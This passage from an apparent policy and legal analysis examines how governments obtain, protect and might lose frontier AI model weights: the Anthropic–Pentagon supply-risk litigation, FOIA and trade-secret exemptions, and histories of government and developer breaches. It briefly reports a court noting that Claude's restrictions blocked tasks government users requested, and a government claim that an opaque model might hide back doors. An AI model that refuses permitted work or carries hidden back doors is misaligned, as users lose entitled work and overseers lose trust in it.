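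Companies can also withdraw voluntary access. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to give the institute Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* gives no confirmed reason, but cites a Financial Times report that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The American request that US agencies test new models first may explain the decision. General distrust of the institute's security seems less likely, because Anthropic had given it in-depth access before, though the company may have considered this model more sensitive.

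### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department was about how the military could use Claude, not about a refused safety test. It still affects oversight because, in the same year, the federal government was testing Anthropic's models through CAISI, buying them and fighting the company in court.

The department cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

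On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and in March Hegseth designated the company a risk under two separate laws. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

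The government's argument depended partly on the opacity of AI models. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He described Claude as a "black box", controlled by a hostile company, that might contain hidden biases or back doors. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Thayer (2026), who supports the department, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

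Anthropic answered that once a model was running on the department's systems, the company could not alter it, switch it off or see the prompts. Each new version went into use only after the department and its cloud providers had tested it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the department that the company did not object to the operation in question. Anthropic believed the government was punishing it for its opinions on AI safety. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply stop buying a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

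Two courts have reached different results, partly because the two laws define the risk differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California set aside the designation made under the narrower law, which is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

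On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the broader law, passed in 2018, as covering anyone who manipulates a product so that it won't perform a function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deceptive subversion, not a contractor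 that openly enforces its terms.

The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

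The argument that opaque models are a security risk could lead to requests for much deeper access, since one obvious remedy is to let the government look inside them. Inspecting the current weights would not have answered the majority's concern about future versions. To address that concern, the department would need to know how Anthropic trains its models, and training methods are the hardest thing for a developer to protect once it has shared them.

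The litigation also gives developers a reason to be less candid with officials. In January Amodei explained the proposed restrictions to Michael by email, saying they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. The government included the correspondence in its official record of the decision, then filed the entire record on the court's public docket. A developer asked for a frank account of a model's weaknesses might reasonably ask whether that account could also be made public.

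Yet Anthropic kept sharing. It briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before releasing it outside the company in April, and later gave government partners access. News reports at the time said the NSA had started to deploy it. Anthropic may have had public-spirited reasons, but it also had commercial ones. RUSI observes that giving the government early access can help a developer win contracts, and that a company the government has just labelled a risk has little leverage to refuse.

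## How trade-secret and freedom-of-information law protects what is handed over

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including competitors and foreigners, ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Congress has barred intelligence agencies, but not civilian offices such as CAISI, from answering requests by foreign governments. A journalist might ask CAISI for the weights of a model it tested before release, along with the developer's training report, which describes the architecture, the choice of data, the training method and the company's own safety tests. The journalist would almost certainly not get the weights or the training method, but might get the company's safety results, and would have a better chance of getting the scores from CAISI's own tests.

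### Whether CAISI has a record to release

FOIA covers only agency records. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that material qualifies only if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. A right to obtain the material isn't enough. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. The government could have demanded the data but had never done so, and the Court held that there was no agency record to release.

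The same reasoning should apply to a model that stays on the developer's servers while CAISI's testers use it through an account. CAISI has never obtained the weights, so the journalist's request for them fails at the start. But remote access doesn't protect the testers' prompts, transcripts, scores and emails, because CAISI created those records. If an inspector reads the training report at the company's office and takes no notes, CAISI has no record of it, but if the company emails a copy, CAISI has obtained a record.

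A copy is a harder case if it sits on government hardware but the developer can still lock or delete it. The D.C. Circuit decides who controls a document by asking what its creator intended, whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely, how far staff have relied on it, and whether it has become part of the agency's files. A developer that keeps the decryption keys can argue that the agency can't dispose of the copy freely, but the testers' reliance on the model would count against the developer. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a "record". A developer would be unwise to depend on these arguments, and it probably wouldn't need to, because Exemption 4 applies even if the copy is a CAISI record.

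### What counts as a trade secret

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets. It also covers "commercial or financial information" that comes from a person and is privileged or confidential.

The broad definition of a trade secret comes from the 1939 *Restatement of Torts*, a legal reference work. It includes any formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who lack it, which would cover most of the training report. The D.C. Circuit rejected this definition for FOIA in 1983. The Tenth Circuit did the same in 1990, observing that the definition would leave the rest of Exemption 4 with nothing to cover.

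These courts adopted a narrower definition, under which a trade secret is a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device for making or processing goods. It must be the product of innovation or substantial effort and relate directly to production. The Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4 lists drug formulas and aircraft blueprints among the things that have qualified, but a description of how an airbag performs did not qualify.

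The training method fits the narrow definition easily. The weights probably fit too, because they produce the answers customers pay for, though a requester could argue they are the finished product. The results of safety tests on a finished model look more like the airbag data.

A recent decision shows how broadly a court can interpret "production". In 2023 Tyson Foods asked the Agriculture Department to approve a climate-friendly label for a brand of beef. An environmental group then requested Tyson's method of accounting for greenhouse gas emissions and a table of their sources. The group argued that these documents only assessed the beef's effect on the climate. In *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), published on LAW.co, Judge Amit Mehta held that they were trade secrets because Tyson could not make and sell the labelled product without them. By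 the same reasoning, a safety test that a developer uses during training to choose between versions of a model might count as part of production.

### Confidential business information

Material that isn't a trade secret can still qualify as confidential commercial information. The guide says the great majority of Exemption 4 cases concern this category.

In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, the Ninth Circuit held that information is commercial only if it is itself made for sale or itself describes an exchange of goods or services for profit (Johnstone, 2025). The case concerned reports on the sex, race and job categories of federal contractors' employees. The Labor Department argued that readers could use the headcounts to estimate how much work a contractor could do and how profitable it was. The court found this connection too indirect and upheld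 an order to release the reports.

Weights count as made for sale because developers sell access to them. Safety results are probably commercial too, since courts have treated health and safety data on medical devices and a nuclear industry body's reports on its plants as commercial. But if the training report gave only the number of people on the company's safety team, that figure would look much like the contractors' headcounts. Descriptions of internal governance are also vulnerable to disclosure. In 2021 a New York court refused to treat information about Volkswagen's compliance programme as commercial because the government had not shown that it was closely tied to sales or profits. An agency can't withhold a document merely because it would embarrass the company.

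Exemption 4 may not cover CAISI's own test results, because it applies only to information "obtained from a person" and courts don't count the federal government as a person. In 1969 a New York court held that data from the Veterans Administration's tests of hearing aids had not come from a person. Manufacturers had supplied the hearing aids, but government staff had tested them with their own expertise and equipment. Scores that CAISI obtains by running its own hacking exercises look similar.

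Other courts have read the protection more broadly. The Ninth Circuit applied it to inspectors' observations of the colour, weight and sugar content of a company's raisins. A Washington court applied it to aviation officials' comments that could have let a reader work out what an aircraft manufacturer had told them. A developer could argue that detailed transcripts of CAISI's tests similarly reveal what it supplied, though the argument is much weaker for a single score.

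### What *Argus Leader* changed

Until 2019, a company that had been required to submit information usually had to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. For information that companies volunteered, the D.C. Circuit began in 1992 to ask only whether they customarily kept it from the public.

The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much individual shops received in food-stamp payments. The Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary, because the Agriculture Department had long promised the shops secrecy.

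Lower courts have since disagreed about whether a company needs an assurance of confidentiality from the agency. Judges in Washington generally treat an assurance as one factor among several, and Mehta noted in the Tyson case that they have not required one for information a company volunteers. Some courts elsewhere have assumed that a company does need one. The assurance can be implied. Courts have ordered disclosure where the agency had announced that it would publish the information, which is the opposite of an assurance.

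This helps a developer that shares material with CAISI voluntarily, and a written promise of confidentiality would remove most of the remaining doubt. The developer would be in a weaker position under S.2938, the Senate bill that would compel disclosure of weights, because the bill contains no promise of confidentiality.

The developer must also prove that it keeps the material private. Courts look for restricted access, confidentiality markings and non-disclosure agreements, and they expect sworn evidence. Tyson showed that only a small internal group and consultants bound by contract had seen its documents. Unless a developer has published a model's weights, it could offer similar evidence about them, even if it stores them with a cloud company under contract.

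### Foreseeable harm

Under a condition Congress added in 2016, an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The agency has to explain the harm for the particular information and can't rely on a general statement that releasing such records would be bad for business.

For Exemption 4, the Second Circuit and judges in Washington look for harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests, which restores part of the test the Supreme Court discarded in *Argus Leader*. In 2019, a federal court in northern California applied a standard that is easier to meet, holding that disclosure necessarily destroys the information's privacy and that this loss is sufficient harm.

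Tyson met the stricter version with a sworn statement from one of its executives, who explained how competitors could use the documents to reverse-engineer its production process and bring out a similar product without the same research costs. Tyson had meanwhile settled a separate lawsuit by agreeing to stop making certain climate claims for five years unless experts substantiated them. Mehta found that the settlement made no difference, because the agency could not have foreseen it and Tyson could still use the work for a later product.

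CAISI could easily explain the harm from releasing current weights, because anyone with enough hardware could run the model without paying for it. It would have to go through the training report part by part, because FOIA requires agencies to release anything they can reasonably separate from exempt material. A paragraph on a training technique that competitors have since published would be hard to withhold. Developers' methods go out of date quickly, so a request for a three-year-old report has a better chance of succeeding than a request for a new one. FOIA is therefore of little use to a state that wants current methods.

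### How the developer can object

A federal agency normally has to notify a company before releasing confidential business information the company submitted. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to give the company time to object, and to explain their reasons in writing if they decide to disclose anyway. When the Labor Department notified contractors in Johnstone's case, 4,141 of them objected and the department withheld 16,755 of their reports. It released the reports of all those that didn't object. A developer that overlooks such a notice may lose its protection without any judge reviewing the matter.

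If CAISI decided to release the training report, the developer could sue to block the release, in what is called a "reverse FOIA" suit. The leading case is *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing information about the company's workforce and affirmative-action programmes. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions permit agencies to withhold records but don't require them to, so a company can't sue under FOIA to keep its information secret. But it can ask a court under the Administrative Procedure Act to set aside a disclosure that breaks another law.

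The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless a statute or regulation authorises it. Before *Argus Leader*, the D.C. Circuit held that the Act covered at least everything in Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. Without such authorisation, an agency therefore had to withhold whatever the exemption allowed it to withhold. The Supreme Court widened Exemption 4 in *Argus Leader*, and the Department of Justice acknowledges that the exemption and the Act may no longer cover the same information. Weights and training methods should fall within both, but a dispute is more likely over a safety report or a description of internal procedures.

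Courts can sometimes stop a trade secret from spreading after an agency releases it by mistake. In 1993 an Oregon court temporarily barred a FOIA requester from disclosing a secret chemical formula obtained this way. Such an order works only while the requester is within the court's jurisdiction and hasn't yet posted the information online.

### When other exemptions are firmer

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national security. Judges rarely overrule an agency's assessment that disclosure would harm national security, and classified documents are also subject to strict handling rules, which Exemption 4 doesn't impose. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It can readily classify CAISI's secret test questions and the results that depend on them, and it might classify a copy of the weights in its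 own custody. It would have much more trouble classifying weights held only on a private company's servers.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or specifically allows an agency to withhold. The 2016 harm requirement doesn't apply to it, and where the statute leaves the agency no choice, officials can't later decide to release the information. Several statutes could matter for AI:

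- A 1959 law allows the NSA to withhold almost anything about its activities. Records of the NSA's tests of a model would therefore be much better protected than CAISI's.
- The federal law on cooperative research agreements forbids a government laboratory to disclose a partner's trade secrets and confidential business information. It also allows the laboratory to protect results of the joint research for up to five years. If CAISI's unpublished agreements take this form, they could cover the test scores that Exemption 4 may miss.
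- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government under it. This could cover a developer's report of a software flaw its model had found, but not obviously a training recipe.

The 2015 law is also temporary, so a developer relying on it has to check when it expires as well as what it protects. According to Protect Democracy, its protections lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Congress then extended them twice, most recently to 30 September 2026.

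### Leaks and misuse by officials

Violating the Trade Secrets Act carries a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and a convicted employee also loses their job. This might deter an official from telling a friend at a rival laboratory about a training method, but the sentence is light compared with the value of the information. An official who stole the method for a foreign government would face up to 15 years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The Trade Secrets Act applies mainly to federal officers and employees, so an overseer that brings in outside assessors needs to bind them by contract.

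A developer that wants money from the government after a leak has three main routes:

1. It can sue for breach of contract, if its agreement is a binding contract that allows damages. A memorandum of understanding may not be.
2. It can sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some claims for wrongs by federal employees that would be unlawful if a private person committed them.
3. It can claim under the Constitution's Fifth Amendment that the government has taken its property without just compensation.

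*Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005) shows how a claim under the Tort Claims Act could succeed. A drug company alleged that the Food and Drug Administration had posted its trade secrets on the agency's website. The government replied that the Act doesn't cover officials' policy judgements. The D.C. Circuit let the claim proceed because officials have no discretion to disclose trade secrets unlawfully.

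A developer whose weights were stolen from an agency's network would have a harder case. The government could argue that decisions about how much to spend on security, and on which defences, are policy judgements, which the Tort Claims Act excludes. The developer would have a better chance if staff had broken a specific mandatory rule, such as one requiring them to keep the weights off any machine connected to the internet. Executive Order 14409 sets no security standard, so it would do little to help a developer show such a breach. A detailed standard in the framework or in a contract would help developers win compensation as well as improve security.

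### *Monsanto* and the promise made at submission

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court considered when the government owes compensation for deliberately disclosing or using secrets that a company gave to a regulator. Monsanto had submitted health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress changed the law in 1978 to let the agency publish much of this data and use it when considering rivals' applications.

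The Court held that trade secrets are property protected by the Fifth Amendment. Their value depends on keeping others out, so disclosure can destroy them. But the Court also asked whether Monsanto could reasonably have expected secrecy when it submitted each set of data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Was disclosure or use a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy in the pesticide law | No |
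| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency could not disclose data marked as trade secrets, or use it for rivals without permission | Yes, unless rivals' payments under the law made up the loss |
| From October 1978 | The agency could publish the data, and use it for rivals under set conditions | No |

The information could be equally valuable in all three periods, but the government's promise of confidentiality differed. The Trade Secrets Act was in force before 1972, but the Court held that it did not guarantee confidentiality, partly because it did not forbid the government to use the data itself. After 1978 Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit data anyway, in return for permission to sell its products. Even for the middle period, the Court would not stop the agency from disclosing the data, so Monsanto had to sue for payment afterwards.

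A developer should therefore get a written promise covering both use and disclosure before it hands anything over. If CAISI promised to use a training report only for safety testing, and another department later gave the report to a competitor working on a government contract, the developer would have a strong claim. The claim would be weak if the agreement allowed sharing for any government purpose. The "appropriate" requirements in Executive Order 14409 are too vague to support a confident prediction.

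The outcome under a compulsory law such as S.2938 is less clear. The government could argue that a developer accepts the law's terms in return for permission to deploy its model, as Monsanto did when it registered a pesticide. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand property. It distinguished *Monsanto* by remarking that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like the pesticide or the raisins. The bill assumes that such models are dangerous, so the pesticide comparison seems better, though developers would dispute it.

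None of this helps much after an ordinary theft. The government takes property when it uses or discloses it for a public purpose, and a foreign intelligence service that breaks into a government network is not acting on the government's behalf.

### Congress and foreign spies

FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. If a committee investigating CAISI asked for the training report, CAISI could not cite Exemption 4 to refuse. CAISI could ask the committee to limit who reads it, and courts generally presume that committees will protect confidential material. But the committee could publish the report, and the Constitution largely protects members from lawsuits over their legislative work. FOIA doesn't apply to Congress's records, so the journalist couldn't use it to get the committee's copy.

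Freedom-of-information exemptions govern how an agency answers requests for records, so they don't prevent espionage. Even if the law never requires CAISI to release the weights, a foreign intelligence service could still break into the server that holds them.

### Whether the law now hides too much

Critics of *Argus Leader* worry that it protects too much. If information is confidential whenever a company keeps it private and an agency promises to do the same, the two can agree to keep almost any business information from the public. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, wrote that FOIA "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". The foreseeable-harm requirement limits such agreements, but courts apply it differently.

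The dispute over the framework required by Executive Order 14409 illustrates this criticism. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), sent to government offices on 7 August, asked for the framework, the legal authority for it and similar records about the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. Ten days later, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a declaration Protect Democracy filed (2026). The group sued on 1 September.

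It argues in its complaint that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies shut out of early access to a model can't find out why. It adds that the information loses its value within weeks, because the government applies the framework to each new model. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported similar concerns among companies, including fears that firms that hadn't been briefed would stay out of a review they knew too little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and describes a coalition of left and right calling for the framework to be published.

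The government answered on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records (60 pages) and withheld all of them. It did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information. The index of withheld documents lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July, a seven-page draft of an executive order, and 28 letters and emails to AI laboratories specifying which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

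Exemption 4 is not the reason the framework itself is secret. The government wrote the framework, so it would struggle to say that it had obtained it from a person. It relied instead on Exemptions 1 and 3, and on Exemption 5, which protects privileged communications within the government. Each of these claims has a visible weakness:

- An official had told reporters in August that the framework was unclassified, according to Protect Democracy. The government may classify a document after someone requests it, but only with a senior official's personal involvement or direction.
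- For Exemption 3 the government cited the 2015 law on cybersecurity information. A set of rules for reviewing models doesn't look like a threat indicator or a defensive measure, though parts of it could describe one.
- Exemption 5 mainly protects advice that officials give before a decision. The framework was finished, and the White House had held meetings with industry to go over it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

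The government used Exemption 4, along with Exemptions 1 and 3, for the messages about trusted partners. It said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to it, and courts have often treated customer lists as commercial information. In 2015 a Washington court also let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme. But in 2023 the D.C. Circuit rejected the Justice Department's explanation for withholding the names of contractors that supplied execution drugs. The court reasoned that although disclosure might harm the contractors' business, this did not make the names themselves commercial.

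A customer list shows whom a developer sells to, but the messages show which of those customers the government decided to clear. In 2021 a Washington court made a similar distinction, holding that a refinery's request for an exemption from fuel rules was information obtained from a person but that the agency's decision on the request was not. If the same reasoning applied here, the government might have to disclose some of its clearance decisions even if it could withhold the rest of the customer lists.

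The argument for secrecy is that developers take part voluntarily and may stop if their information leaks. The Supreme Court recognised this interest in *Argus Leader*, and it is a good reason to withhold weights, training methods and the names of customers the government never considered. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the rules under which developers take part, because those rules reveal no company's technology. According to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled on the refusal by 6 November. FOIA allows a judge to read the seven-page framework in private before deciding whether the public may see it.

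## How likely a government copy is to be stolen

No spy is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights from an overseer. This is only mildly reassuring, because few overseers, if any, have held such weights for long. The better evidence is indirect and comes from how well agencies have protected other secrets and how well developers have protected their own.

### Breaches of ordinary government networks

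Most civilian agencies do their daily work on unclassified networks with some connection to the internet. These are the best-known break-ins to such networks since 2015.

| Target | Way in | Duration | What the intruders reached | Suspected culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management (2015) | A contractor's stolen login | About a year | Background-check records on 21.5 million people | China |
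| About nine federal agencies, through SolarWinds (2020) | A tampered update to network-management software | Up to nine months | Mostly email | Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| State and Commerce departments (2023) | Forged logins to email hosted by Microsoft | At least six weeks | About 60,000 State Department emails; the Commerce Secretary's mailbox | A China-linked group |
| CISA's chemical-security database (2024) | A flaw in a supplier's remote-access device | Up to four days | Possibly plants' security plans; no evidence of copying | Nobody named |
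| Treasury (2024) | A key stolen from a remote-support supplier | Up to about three months | Unclassified documents on staff computers | China |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, OCC (disclosed 2025) | An unauthorised administrator account | About 20 months | Over 150,000 emails | Unknown |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (2025) | A flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software | Apparently days | A small number of systems; no known loss of classified data | China-linked groups |
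| FBI surveillance records (2026) | A third party | Undisclosed | Phone numbers of people under surveillance | China |
| FBI staff records (2026) | Reportedly a flaw in personnel software | Undisclosed | Employees' details, including intelligence roles | ShinyHunters, a hacking group |

In eight of the nine cases, the intruders got in through a contractor or a supplier's product, so an agency can follow all its own rules and still lose its secrets. For the theft of FBI staff data, that count relies on the hackers' own account, which *ShinyHunters Claims FBI Hack Via PeopleSoft Zero Day* (Muncaster, 2026) reports as a claim. In the 2023 case, the intruders used one of Microsoft's keys to sign forged logins and got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, according to *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms* (Industrial Cyber). A federal review board put much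 of the blame on Microsoft's lax security, according to *Microsoft Accused of Cascade of Errors in 2013 Chinese Outlook Attack* (Redmondmag, 2024). The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, was a victim in both 2020 and 2023.

CISA, the agency that defends other US federal agencies against cyberattacks, has itself been breached. In January 2024 it ordered agencies to deal with flaws in remote-access devices made by Ivanti. Days later someone broke into CISA's own Ivanti device, which served a database of security information about chemical plants. Security Affairs quotes CISA's finding that the intruder returned several times over two days but apparently got no further than the device. CISA (2024) still had to warn companies that the intruder might have seen their vulnerability assessments and site security plans. These documents resemble the descriptions of a developer's defences that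 an AI inspector might collect. A company that gets such a warning can't tell whether anyone has read its plans, so it may have to change its defences anyway.

Most of these thieves took email and documents. An agency may well receive a developer's safety report or an account of its training methods by email, but it is unlikely to keep a terabyte of weights there. If it stores the weights on a separate system, the documents are probably the easier target. The weights' size gives only limited protection, though. ShinyHunters says it took two to three terabytes from the FBI (Washenko, 2026, *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have 2-3TB of sensitive information about FBI employees*). If that is true, even a criminal group can steal terabytes of data from a counterintelligence agency.

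Intruders can also change what they find. Suspected Russian hackers broke into the federal courts' case system in 2025 and reportedly tried to alter records in cases against suspects linked to the Russian government, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations*. Someone with similar access to a testing office's systems could alter a model's scores.

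A list of failures exaggerates the risk because it leaves out the agencies that had none. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official quoted in SOFX's *FBI Wiretap Network Breach May Have Exposed China's Own U.S. Spy Operations*, says only a few agencies declare a "major incident" each year under the federal security law. There are roughly a hundred agencies, so a typical one might have a few chances in a hundred of declaring one in a given year. That is a crude guide to the risk for weights. Many major incidents don't touch an agency's most valuable secrets, which pushes the estimate too high. But it is also pushed too low, because agencies can't declare breaches they haven't noticed and an office holding several unreleased frontier models would attract more capable attackers than most agencies do.

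### How the banks reacted to the OCC breach

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Hackers got into its email in June 2023 and read more than 150,000 messages, according to Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack*. The messages included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. The intrusion lasted until Microsoft discovered it in February 2025, according to MPA's *Major banks restrict data sharing after OCC cyber breach*.

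In April the OCC told Congress about the breach, and JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the agency information electronically. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, report this from unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the banks feared for their own computer networks. Other reports mention a fear that thieves would use the stolen messages for extortion or to plan attacks. That fear was reasonable, since the emails may have included reports on the banks' cybersecurity, according to GRC Report's *OCC Email Breach Prompts JPMorgan & BNY Mellon to Curb Data Sharing*. Some banks had kept sending information without knowing the full extent of the breach, which they had learned only recently.

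Bank of America kept sending data but moved to channels it considered more secure, according to Bursztynsky's *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau*. The OCC later reorganised and gave its technology and security function a higher rank.

The banks could change how they sent information, but they could not leave supervision, because the OCC has legal powers over them. CAISI and UK AISI have no such powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill for its access. A developer that learned of a 20-month breach at a testing office could stop sending models, and the office, having already lost the secrets of that developer's last model, would also lose access to its next one. The OCC case also suggests that an overseer should tell developers about a breach early, even if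 the news is embarrassing. Late notice gives a thief more time to use what was stolen, and it gives every developer a reason to assume the worst the next time.

### Classified networks and insiders

The 2026 theft of surveillance records from the FBI took place on an unclassified system, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). An overseer could instead keep weights on a classified network, which has no ordinary internet connection and is open only to people who have passed background checks. Foreign hackers have found such networks much harder to enter, but in 2008 an infected flash drive carried foreign malware onto the US military's classified systems.

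The best-known losses from classified networks came from people with permission to use them. Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a large number of agency files in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents with an online chat group in 2022 and 2023.

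Two other cases show that insiders can take files as large as a model. In 2016 the FBI searched the home of Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, and seized what prosecutors said was about 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified. The same year Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole a collection of the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks published in 2017. The CIA could not determine exactly how much he took, and its internal review put the amount between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The review added that the agency might still not have known about the theft if a foreign state had received the tools and not published them. A theft of model weights could go unnoticed in the same way.

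The closest precedent for losing a model that is good at hacking is probably the theft of NSA tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017. No one has publicly established how the group got them. North Korean hackers built one of the tools into WannaCry, a program that spread around the world in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw that the tool exploited, which organisations could install to protect themselves. There is no equivalent patch for a stolen model, because whoever has it can keep using it to look for new flaws.

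Breaches of ordinary networks also make insiders easier to recruit. The background-check forms stolen from the Office of Personnel Management described people's debts, relatives and foreign contacts. The FBI records stolen in 2026 identify analysts who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance, according to *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A foreign intelligence service could use either set of records to decide whom to approach at a facility that holds weights.

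The public record of breaches is less complete for classified networks than for ordinary ones, because governments can classify the breach itself. Still, the record supports keeping weights on a classified network if a government has to hold them. A classified network does less to protect know-how, which an employee can remember and pass on.

### The developers' own record

Developers have had thefts too. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files contained know-how rather than model weights. Google's controls did not stop the uploads in time.

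In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The public learned about the breach from a newspaper more than a year later.

More recent incidents have mostly involved suppliers or mistakes. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken the names and email addresses of some of its business users from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, by including the wrong file in a software release. In April it said it was investigating a report that outsiders had used its Mythos model through a contractor's systems. None of these incidents is publicly known to have exposed a frontier model's weights.

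The two leaks of weights that RAND counted are more relevant to an overseer's copy. Meta gave its first Llama model to selected researchers in 2023, and within about a week anyone could download a copy. Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked its model. Both leaks seem to have come from recipients the developer had given a copy, and an overseer with custody would be another such recipient. A government testing office should be more careful than a group of academic researchers, but the developer has little control over a copy once either has it.

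A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from either party's servers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on the answers. American agencies warned about this practice, called distillation, in September. Distillation slightly reduces the extra harm from theft, because a rival may already have part of what it wants. But those accounts reached the public version of Claude, which has safeguards. A testing office's copy without safeguards, or its transcripts, would still give a foreign service answers it couldn't get that way.

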